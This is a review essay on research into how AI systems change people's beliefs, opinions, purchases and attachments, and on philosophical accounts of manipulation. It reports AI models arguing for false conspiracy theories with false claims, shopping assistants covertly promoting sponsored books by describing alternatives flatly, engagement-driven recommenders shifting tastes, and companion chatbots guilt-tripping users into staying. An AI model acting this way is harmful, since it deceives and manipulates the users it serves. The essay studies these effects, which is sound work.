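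In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) compared a conversation with an AI to a plain list of facts. In the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, they recruited 789 Americans, some of whom suspected that the attempt was faked and others that it was an inside job. People who discussed their theory with an AI ended up believing it less than people who read a fact sheet or chatted with an AI about something else, a moderate difference of 0.38 standard deviations. Either the AI's facts better addressed each person's reasons, or the conversation had an effect beyond that of the facts.

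#### Arguing for a false theory

If good evidence does the work, an AI should find it harder to argue for a false theory than against one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for it or against it, at random. About nine in ten of the theories were false. These are the average changes in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the first three experiments:

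| Model | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the AI was free to lie, truth gave it no advantage on average. Telling it to be accurate cut the share of plainly false claims in favour of the theories from 23% to 6%, and reduced its persuasive effect in their favour by almost two-thirds. Part of this drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI failed to argue for the theory at all. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still only 64% of the standard model's. The false claims therefore accounted for some of the persuasion, which suggests that people respond to what an AI tells them and not only to its fluency or manner.

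Afterwards, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The new beliefs were clearly open to counterevidence. But the drop below the starting level looks like the overshooting that occurs in corrections about politicians, so it doesn't prove that evidence had created the beliefs.

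The fourth experiment shows why it is risky to infer behaviour from belief. Participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theories, belief rose by 23 points, but the share of people who would publicly post in favour rose by only 9 points, an increase that could have been due to chance. Across all four models in that experiment, arguing against the theories cut the share by 24 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

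### Political opinions and the number of claims

The largest experiments on AI persuasion measure attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

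The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The most persuasive was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person never added more than a point.

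The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across versions of the experiment.

The 44% figure describes the differences between versions. It is not the share of persuasion due to information, and it does little to explain why a typical conversation persuades anyone. The average version moved opinion by 9.4 points and contained 5.6 claims. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for only 1.7 points. The most persuasive versions moved opinion by 15.9 points with 22.1 claims. The 16.5 extra claims would add about 5 points, which is most of the extra 6.5. On this rough calculation, claims explain much of why some conversations persuade more than others, but they leave most of the average effect unexplained.

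The calculation assumes that every claim adds the same amount, but the first few may well matter most. The unexplained part could also be rational, because an argument can give someone a reason without containing a checkable fact. For example, it can point out that their view on one tax conflicts with their view on another.

#### More claims, less accuracy

Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

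The falsehoods seem to have been a side effect of producing so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. This is partly reassuring, but it also means that people didn't penalise the false claims.

#### Slowing the AI down

The number of claims wasn't randomly assigned in the 2025 experiments. An instruction to use facts may change a model's tone or the length of its answers, so some of the apparent effect of claims may come from those changes. A later set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to isolating volume. AI models were more persuasive than human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote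 54 words and took a minute and a half.

The researchers then made one version of the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI became no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. This is the best evidence so far that the volume of information gives AI its advantage over people.

The experiment is weaker evidence that information explains the whole effect. The slower AI made only a third as many claims as the faster one, but it still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, about 70% as much. Besides reducing the number of claims, slowing the AI down lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned by 12 points, and their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by 6 or 7 points each.

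The accuracy of the claims again mattered surprisingly little. Across the human and AI conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were barely more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little persuasion, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the first two, people respond to what the claims say, so they have reasons for the change even if some of the claims are false. The third is closer to the case of the shopper who came to trust coffee maker B because an assistant kept praising it. If the third explanation is right, twenty irrelevant facts would work about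 as well as twenty relevant ones. An experiment could test this by keeping the number of claims the same and varying their relevance to the issue.

The AI's effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This would happen if people forgot the facts or if a passing enthusiasm wore off, so the drop doesn't favour either explanation.

#### Votes

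A change in someone's vote is even harder to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) as showing that AI can shift voters' preferences. A voter who warms to a candidate may have learned something about the candidate's record, or may have started to care more about an issue on which the candidate was always strong. Only the first is a change in belief about the candidate, but the voter's rating of the candidate would go up in both cases.

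### Petitions and donations

If an AI changed a belief, and the belief then changed both what people said and what they did, the AI's effects on opinions and actions should tend to be correlated. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, looked for this pattern with 14,779 people, some of whom could sign real petitions or give money to charity. AI did persuade people to act, but the researchers found no evidence of this correlation. Conversations full of information, which are very good at changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act.

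An explanation of how AI changes people's opinions may therefore not carry over to what they do. This doesn't make their actions non-rational. Someone can be fully convinced by a petition and not bother to sign it, and a reminder that signing takes ten seconds may then do more to get them to sign than more facts about the cause.

In the last of the 2026 experiments against human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so this looks like persuasion by information. But participants also rated the AI above the fundraisers on emotional appeal, getting them to plan how they would give, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. They rated it higher on all 14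 questions of this kind, so the ratings may only show that they felt persuaded.

Suppose a donor who had always cared about children's welfare gave because they learned from the AI that a pound does more good than they had thought. That change would be driven by information. Another donor might have known this already and given because the AI made it awkward to refuse. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to ask people how much good they think a pound does, before and after the conversation.

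### Do people treat AI advice as evidence?

It's hard to say how much someone should have changed their mind on a political question, but easier on a simple factual one. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed each of 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation that read either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. Accurate answers raised their chance of a $6 bonus. The study produced 60,252 pairs of before-and-after beliefs.

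Bayes' theorem gives a standard to compare them with. In terms of odds, it is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = L \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability before the recommendation, $p'$ is the probability after it, and $L$ is how many times likelier the recommendation is if the person is over 21 than if they aren't. The AI said "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so $L$ = 82.5 ÷ 30 = 2.75. Here is how participants responded to that recommendation:

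| Belief before | Belief after, by Bayes' theorem | Participants' average belief after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 32% |
| About 45% | 69% | About 53% |
| About 95% | 98% | Within a point of where they began |

Participants who had been nearly certain that someone was under 21 changed their answers far too much, while those who had been unsure changed theirs too little. In 79% of all cases, participants didn't change their answer at all.

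This standard assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's own, but a face that looks old for its age may fool both. Kovach and colleagues point out that, without this assumption, almost any revision is rational for someone with suitable beliefs about the AI. The exception is a person who starts out completely certain, whom no recommendation should move. The large jumps may also have a sensible explanation. Someone who had glanced at a photograph and answered 2% might look again when the AI disagrees and notice something they had missed.

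A rule much simpler than Bayes' theorem describes the answers better. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if it already agrees with the AI, and otherwise move it a little over halfway towards 50%. The rule accounts for 91% of the predictable variation in people's average answers, compared with 42% for a flexible version of Bayes' theorem that lets people give too much or too little weight to the AI and to their own first impression. However, the flexible version fits about a third of individual participants better. Most people seem to have treated the recommendation as an objection to their answer, without weighing how strong the objection was.

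The researchers told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, and this made little difference to how they used it. The two groups had little reason to behave differently, because the informed participants later put the AI's accuracy at 68% on average and the others guessed 67%. The result is therefore weak evidence that people failed to use the information.

The advice raised the share of faces for which participants' answers were on the right side of 50% from 62% to 66%. People therefore used the advice as information, but because the AI was right 76% of the time, they could have gained much more from it.

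#### Detail and tone

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured factual beliefs and opinions separately. They asked 304 people to rate statements from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI's answer. The AI was always right on factual statements, such as where the 2016 Olympics took place. On opinions, it was equally likely to support or oppose the participant's view.

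People moved towards the AI's position by 15.4 points on factual statements and by 10.9 on opinions. A larger shift on facts is reasonable, because the AI can have information the person lacks. But the shift on opinions is substantial, given that the AI picked its side at random. Participants didn't know this, and the AI's comments did contain arguments, so some participants may have read a consideration they hadn't thought of.

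Answers with more facts, statistics and sources moved people an estimated 3.7 points further. The researchers also varied the tone while keeping the content the same. People moved by 10.6 points when the AI hedged, 15.6 when it stated its answer plainly, and 13.2 when it used phrases such as "undoubtedly". Stating the answer plainly instead of hedging therefore had at least as much effect as adding the extra detail.

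The effect of tone is not clearly non-rational, because an honest adviser's hedging is a reason to trust the answer less. In this experiment, the researchers added hedges regardless of how reliable the answer was, so the hedges gave no evidence of reliability, but participants couldn't have known that. Relying on tone in this way also means that any AI that sounds surer than it should can mislead people.

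### Shopping assistants that favour sponsored products

An experiment on book buying shows how far an AI can move people's choices when it has no good reason to offer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". The sponsored books were therefore no better for the reader, on average, than the others, and a reader who knew all about every book would choose a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

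| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books first | 22% |
| AI assistant, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 27% |
| AI assistant told to promote sponsored books | 61% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% |
| AI assistant told to promote them without being noticed | 41% |

Talking to an AI made little difference unless the AI was instructed to sell. The sponsored books were not better than the others, so the increase from 27% to 61% can't be due to evidence that they were.

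Even so, much of it may have come from changes in belief. The assistants rarely lied outright. They described sponsored books at length and explained how those books matched the reader's request, but described the other books flatly or added caveats. This weaker treatment of the alternatives predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than the praise did, although the researchers didn't vary the two independently and so can't be sure that it caused the choice. A reader who has heard why one book suits them, and almost nothing about the other four, has a reason to pick that book, even though the assistant is at fault for selectively leaving information out.

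Salvi and colleagues also let participants choose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and those the AI had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as those who had used the search page. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked with a persuasive AI, or roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep it. The share fell by only about 1 point in the search-page group.

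The researchers take this as a sign that the AI had produced genuine conviction. That seems too strong, because participants could swap their book for a dollar but not for a different book. Someone might regret being steered away from a novel they would have liked more and still value the one they got at more than a dollar. A better test would describe all five books equally well and let people choose again.

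#### Do warnings help?

On present evidence, warnings and labels do little to reduce an AI's influence on people's choices. Together, they reduced the rate at which people chose sponsored books from 61% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without labels, only 22% of the people whom the AI was openly trying to persuade noticed any bias. Labels made people better at identifying which books the AI had promoted, but most still did badly. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a similar result for political messages, where labelling them as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive.

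A warning gives people a reason to discount what the AI says, but it doesn't supply what the AI left out. A reader who sees the word "Sponsored" still knows a lot about one book and little about the rest. If missing information is the problem, it would probably help more than a warning to require the assistant to describe the alternatives properly, or to let a second assistant with nothing to sell describe them. This experiment didn't test either remedy.

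### How far information explains the changes

The strongest evidence that information explains these changes of mind comes from studies in which researchers changed what the AI could say. When they restricted it to accurate claims, its arguments for false theories became weaker. When they limited the number of claims it could make, it lost its advantage over human debaters. If charm or flattery caused most of the persuasion, both restrictions should have had smaller effects.

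Accuracy hardly affects how persuasive a claim is, a change of tone can matter as much as added detail, and people who lean strongly one way overreact to a one-line recommendation. These findings are evidence against the idea that people use what an AI tells them as they should. They don't show that the AI changed what anyone fundamentally wants, because each could reflect a change in belief that happened for poor reasons. The same is true of the sponsored books. A reader who wanted a good thriller before the conversation probably still wanted one afterwards, and had only come to think that the sponsored book was one.

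The results on attitudes, votes and donations could still include changes in fundamental preference, since a single rating or choice can't reveal them. Researchers studying a carbon tax, for example, could ask people how much they think the tax would cut emissions and raise fuel bills, and how large a cut in emissions would justify a given rise in bills. If an AI's arguments changed only people's estimates of the tax's effects, and support for the tax moved as far as those estimates implied, information would be a good explanation. If the cut in emissions they required also changed, the AI would have altered how they weigh emissions against bills, though it might have done so by giving them a reason.

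## How do repetition and habituation change what people like?

Repeated exposure makes people like many neutral things slightly more, up to a point, and makes claims seem truer. Enjoyment of something constant tends to fade, but the urge to go back to it may not. Most experiments on AI persuasion tested a single conversation. Recommenders and chatbots can show the same person similar content for months, so these slower effects may matter more in practice.

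### Liking what is familiar

The mere exposure effect is a rise in liking that comes simply from encountering something. In a classic experiment from *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) showed 72 people supposedly Turkish adjectives on cards and had them pronounce each one. Some words came up once, and others two, five, ten or 25 times. The participants then guessed how good or bad each word's meaning was. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them often. Because people might just have favoured words they had learned to say, Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that participants only looked at, for about two seconds at a time. The effect appeared for all but one of the characters.

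Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to five raised them about as much as going from five to 25. This would explain why seeing an ordinary English word ten more times doesn't raise its rating, since people have already seen it thousands of times.

These participants were guessing what a word meant, which is a belief. *Headlines win elections* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) has the same ambiguity in a more realistic setting. Participants browsed 40 pages of a made-up newspaper to follow share prices. Each headline named a politician called Smith or Jones, and the researchers chose at random which name would appear in nearly all of them. In a mock election afterwards, people mostly voted for the frequent name. In the first experiment, where the headlines were neutral or mildly positive, the effect size corresponds to about 80% of the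 vote. The preference disappeared when the headlines were decidedly negative. But participants also saw the frequent candidate as more vigorous, so they may have voted for a quality they thought the candidate had.

*A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises with repeated exposure and then falls. *Advertising Repetition* (2015) puts the peak at about ten exposures for advertisements in experiments. Pfister and colleagues note that the effect can reverse for some kinds of material, especially after 30 or more exposures. The turning point probably varies. Montoya and colleagues found the rise and fall for things people see but not for things they hear, so it may not apply to songs.

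The effect of repetition also depends on how much people like something to begin with. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found that repetition improved ratings of neutral and mildly pleasant smells but didn't change ratings of unpleasant or very pleasant ones. Sometimes the effect doesn't appear. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which people didn't prefer the photographs of faces they had seen more often.

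### Believing what is familiar

Repetition also makes statements seem truer without adding evidence, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, had people read obscure trivia, such as how long giraffes are pregnant, and rate how interesting it was. A week later the same people rated how true statements seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. In the first experiment, statements they had seen before averaged 4.49 and new ones 3.76. Perceived truth kept rising with repetition, up to 27 showings in the second experiment, but the gains shrank, with the largest coming from the second encounter with a statement.

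The usual explanation is fluency, which is how easily the mind processes something. A familiar claim is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign that the claim is true.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96% of published studies reported a significant effect, which suggests that nonsignificant results had gone unpublished. After a correction for this, the effect was 0.37 standard deviations, which is small but hard to eliminate. It persists when people are paid for accurate answers, and Hassan and Barber cite research that found it even for statements that contradicted what participants already knew. Asking people to judge whether a claim is true when they first see it weakens the effect.

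Hassan and Barber used only true statements, so their participants ended up with more accurate beliefs but no better grounds for them. Crude repetition can also reduce belief. In one experiment they describe, people who read the same claim several times in an interview believed it less because they saw the repetition as an attempt to persuade them. The assistant that tells the shopper every day that coffee maker B is built to last may weaken the shopper's belief in the same way.

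### When enjoyment fades

Hedonic adaptation means that a person's response to something fades even though the thing stays the same. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) collects several measurements of it, all on 100-point scales. Students' happiness with a sticker they had put on an everyday object fell by 4.5 points in three days. Happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings, and happiness with a song fell by 15 points between the 10-second and one-minute marks.

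Differences in method may explain why this looks like the opposite of mere exposure. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* points out that exposure experiments usually show everything first and collect ratings later, while fatigue studies collect a new rating at each viewing. Exposure experiments also tend to use meaningless symbols, which have little appeal to lose.

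People can get bored of something without their fundamental preferences changing. Someone who is sick of a song after three plays may have wanted variety all along, and may look forward to hearing it next week as much as before. A recommender that infers tastes from clicks would still record this as a change in preference.

### Conditioning, habit and wanting without liking

Jones, Olson and Fazio (2010) describe evaluative conditioning as a change in attitude toward a thing that comes from pairing it with something pleasant or unpleasant. Zajonc remarked that advertisers believe in exposure but hardly ever rely on it alone, because they always show the product next to something attractive. The pictures of B on sunlit kitchen counters combine repeated exposure with a pleasant pairing.

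In operant conditioning, a person or animal learns from the results of their own actions. A rat that gets food when it presses a button presses it more often. A person who sometimes finds a very funny video by scrolling will probably scroll more. Economists call it habit formation when using something now increases demand for it later, whatever the mechanism.

A habit can continue after the pleasure that started it has faded. Psychologists therefore distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting things they like less and less, most obviously in drug addiction and gambling. This matters for AI systems because clicks are closer to a measure of wanting, while ratings given after a conversation are closer to a measure of liking, so a system trained on only one will miss what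 the other measures.

### Three rules for a simulated user

Curmei and colleagues turned exposure, conditioning and adaptation into rules that a recommender's designers could use to simulate people. As before, $u_t$ stands for the user's preferences at time $t$ and $x_t$ for the item shown. Under mere exposure,

$$u_{t+1} - u_t = \gamma\,(x_t - u_t)$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the effect. Each showing moves the user a fixed fraction of the way towards the item, however much or little they enjoyed it. Hedonic adaptation pulls them back towards a permanent baseline $\bar u$:

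$$u_{t+1} - u_t = \gamma\,(\bar u - u_t)$$

Operant conditioning depends on surprise. If $r_t$ is the user's rating of the item and $\bar r_t$ is an average of their earlier ratings in which recent ones count most, then

$$u_{t+1} - u_t = \gamma\,|s_t|\,\big(\operatorname{sgn}(s_t)\,x_t - u_t\big), \qquad s_t = \arctan(r_t - \bar r_t)$$

Here $\operatorname{sgn}(s_t)$ is 1 for a pleasant surprise and −1 for a disappointment. An item that beats expectations attracts the user, and one that falls short repels them. (The published formula subtracts the ratings in the opposite order, which contradicts the paper's own explanation.)

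Suppose exposure and adaptation both change $u$, the shopper's utility from a B that lasts, which starts at 10. Each day's picture moves $u$ a tenth of the way toward 25, and adaptation moves it a twentieth of the way back toward 10. After one picture, $u$ is 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 11.5. After two, it is 11.5 + 0.1 × 13.5 − 0.05 × 1.5, or about 12.8. After five, it is about 15.6. B still has a 0.4 chance of lasting, but it is now worth about 6.2 to the shopper, who prefers it to A at 6.

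If the pictures continue, $u$ levels off at 20, where the two pulls cancel out (0.1 × 5 = 0.05 × 10). If they then stop, only adaptation still changes $u$. After 14 days without pictures, $u$ has fallen below 15, and the shopper would choose A again.

The result is sensitive to the strength of exposure, which seems to vary a lot. Curmei and colleagues cite an advertising experiment in which people saw pictures of invented but plausible products with different proportions. Each additional exposure made a shape more attractive by an average of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. If every exposure counted equally, ten would add 2 points in the first case and 0.3 in the second, though Zajonc's logarithmic curve makes that assumption doubtful. If a similar presentation weakened the effect of B's pictures in the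 same proportion, from 0.1 to 0.015, $u$ would level off at about 13.5. B would never be worth more than 5.4, and the shopper would keep A.

The exposure rule is too simple in at least two ways. Under it, more exposure never reduces liking, so it can't produce the inverted U. It also moves people towards things they detest as readily as towards things they have no opinion about, which doesn't match how participants responded to the unpleasant odours. Curmei and colleagues say they offer the rules as examples of a method and haven't fitted them to real users. In an earlier simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users drift towards whatever tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Curmei and colleagues criticise that work for not discussing whether people who use recommenders behave that way. If a penalty on preference shifts is calibrated on the wrong kind of simulated user, it may discourage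 the wrong recommendations.

Even so, the simulations are a useful warning. Under the exposure rule, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating drew users towards that one item. The researchers then built a recommender that detected which way a user's tastes had just moved and recommended only items further in that direction. It achieved higher engagement and more varied consumption than a standard recommender because it kept shifting users' preferences, so a company that checked only those two measures would think it had made an improvement.

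### Phones and social media

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran the best experiment on real digital habits, reported in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they studied about 2,000 American adults who used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. Two treatments let them separate habit from poor self-control.

Allcott and colleagues paid some participants to cut back on social media for a limited time. Their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which shows that earlier use had been increasing later use. The experiment also let some participants set limits on their own future screen time, and they used their phones substantially less. Someone who always does what they planned has no reason to set such limits, so this is evidence of self-control problems. Allcott and colleagues estimate that habit and self-control problems together cause about a third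 of social media use.

Habits and self-control problems are different. A habit makes tomorrow's preference depend on today's use, and a person might be happy about that, as with a habit of reading the news. A self-control problem is a conflict between what someone wants in advance and what they want with the phone in their hand. The limits are good evidence of a meta-preference because people chose them before they were tempted. Participants also paid little attention to habit formation when deciding how much to use the apps, which is closer to an error of belief. Telling them that an hour of use today makes an hour tomorrow more likely could help correct that error, though it wouldn't remove the habit.

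The effect may also have persisted because some people who were paid to stay away found that they didn't miss much, which would be learning about their own taste. The experiment varied how much people used the apps, not what the apps recommended, so it can't show how much of the habit the recommendation algorithms created.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

An experiment by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute comes closer to isolating the AI's behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity, and assigned them at random. The versions ranged from cold and formal to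 one that joked, confided and claimed feelings.

On the first day, people rated the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly chatbots a little less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. They rated both about equally helpful throughout.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew, especially among those with friendly chatbots. At the end, people who had talked to friendly chatbots scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who get a friendly chatbot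 instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern.

The experiment is valuable here because how much people wanted the chatbot diverged from how much they enjoyed it. If they wanted it because they had found out how enjoyable it was, they should have wanted it less as they enjoyed it less. They also did not seem to be getting a benefit that took longer to appear, since a month with a friendly chatbot made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health.

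But the divergence is modest. Engagement with the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, and people still rated them above the cold ones at the end. Liking and wanting rose together in 45% of participants, the most common pattern. The sadness grew mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and sadness at a goodbye doesn't amount to a craving. The friendliest version was also less popular than a moderately friendly one, so a developer can't increase attachment without limit by adding warmth.

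After a month, people who had talked to friendly versions were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious. A single conversation didn't produce this shift. Someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings has a reason to be sad about leaving it, so part of what looks like pure wanting may rest on a belief that the friendly manner encouraged without giving any evidence for it.

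The evidence is weaker for longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship was associated with lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. The study didn't assign companions at random, so people whose lives were getting worse may instead have turned to the chatbot more. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so the results don't suggest that most people would find the habit impossible to break.

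### Can repetition be evidence?

But people are often right to trust what is familiar. *Mere Exposure*, a later summary of the research, suggests that repeated exposure can work as a form of conditioning in which the reward is that nothing bad happens. Zajonc's 1968 paper opens with a news report about a student who came to class inside a large black bag. The other students were hostile at first but ended up friendly. The student had sat quietly on a table for two months, which gave them reason to think the student was harmless.

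Ease of processing, or fluency, can be informative too. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* notes that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may deserve more belief. Hassan and Barber describe fluency as a cue that people learn to use because it often accompanies truth. Ye and colleagues mention a supporting experiment in which the illusory truth effect reversed after participants learned to associate ease with falsehood, which would not happen if the effect were a fixed reflex.

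Whether repetition is evidence for a claim depends on why the claim was repeated. Suppose three friends would each independently pass on a claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Hearing it from one friend doubles the odds that it is true. Hearing it from all three multiplies the odds by 8, which raises a probability of 0.4 to 0.84. But if a recommender shows the claim three times because the reader clicked on it the first time, the second and third showings would have happened whether or not the claim was true, so they shouldn't change the odds. If false claims get more clicks because they are more surprising, each repeat is slight evidence *against* the claim.

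People who read the newspaper in Pfister and colleagues' experiment were in a position like that of a recommender's users. In a real country, a politician who is in every headline is probably unusually active, but the name in the experiment was chosen at random, and voters still responded as if the coverage were informative. Warning people may not be enough, since Hassan and Barber cite a study in which repetition increased belief even though participants knew the source was unreliable.

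Safe encounters have a similar weakness, because they are evidence only about the thing encountered. A shopper who has used a friend's B thirty times without a leak has learned something about B, but one who has seen thirty pictures of it has learned only that the pictures are harmless. *Mere Exposure* reports that liking can rise even for things people aren't aware of having seen, so at least some of the effect doesn't come from people weighing their experience.

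If familiarity works partly through a belief that the thing is safe or widely trusted, some of the resulting liking is a derived preference, and the correction test should reveal it. Researchers could tell the shopper that the shop's software chose the pictures to increase sales, and that the pictures carry no information about how well B works. Any liking that faded would have rested on a belief about B, while any that remained would more likely reflect a change in fundamental preference, provided the shopper had taken in the explanation.

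## When does emotional pressure distort a choice, and when does emotion inform it?

Emotion informs a choice when it fits the facts, as fear fits a real danger, and distorts the choice when it doesn't. Repetition takes weeks to work, but an AI system can make someone afraid or guilty with a single message. Experiments show that emotional replies can keep people in a conversation they meant to leave. There is much less evidence that such tactics change what people believe or want. In the largest experiment that counted these tactics, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less influence.

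Suppose a health assistant learns that a user has skipped a screening test for bowel cancer. It explains that the test can find the disease early, when treatment works best, and describes what a late diagnosis is like. The user is frightened and books the test. Another user says goodnight to a companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner. The app replies that it will be all alone, and the user feels guilty and stays for another half hour. Emotion changed both choices, yet most people would want the health assistant to give this warning and would object to the companion's reply.

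### What makes an influence manipulative?

One explanation of the difference is that the companion's reply gives the user nothing to think about. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a statement or action manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage" a person's ability to reflect and deliberate. He objects that manipulation insults people's autonomy and dignity, and that the choices it produces may serve the manipulator instead of the person choosing. His example, in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), is platforms that get people to spend hour after hour on social media.

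The word "sufficiently" is vague. The health assistant's message contains facts to weigh, but a user who is frightened enough may not weigh them. Manipulation can also depend on people's reasoning. A politician might fill speeches with biblical references so that religious voters conclude he is like them and deserves their vote. This works only on voters who draw that conclusion. The companion's user may reason just as competently: "It will be lonely if I go, I don't want it to be lonely, so I'll stay."

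Another explanation is that the companion hides what it is doing, but this doesn't fit every case. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) builds on their account. On this view, emotions are among the weak points that hidden influence can exploit. The companion, for example, presents its reply as affection when its purpose is a longer session. But a guilt trip can be completely obvious and still work. And if the health assistant's developer secretly earned a fee for every test booked, the assistant would have a hidden purpose, although the user's fear would fit the danger as well as before.

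A third account, from Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. According to the summary in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, manipulators try to get someone to violate what the manipulators think are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. Fear should fit the danger, for example, just as a belief should fit the evidence. This account classifies both messages correctly, because skipping the test is dangerous and closing an app wrongs nobody.

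The phrase "what the manipulators think" is hard to apply to AI, because a chatbot trained to prolong sessions may have no view about when guilt is appropriate. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects the trickery account, and the philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. Roughly, a careless influencer wants to be effective and is indifferent to whether the method shows people any reasons. That describes a system trained on engagement quite well. But carelessness is a fault in the influencer, and a careless system will sometimes produce justified fear. To classify the change in the *user*, it's simpler to keep Noggle's idea that an emotion can be faulty and drop the requirement that anybody think so.

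#### Pressure without a mistake

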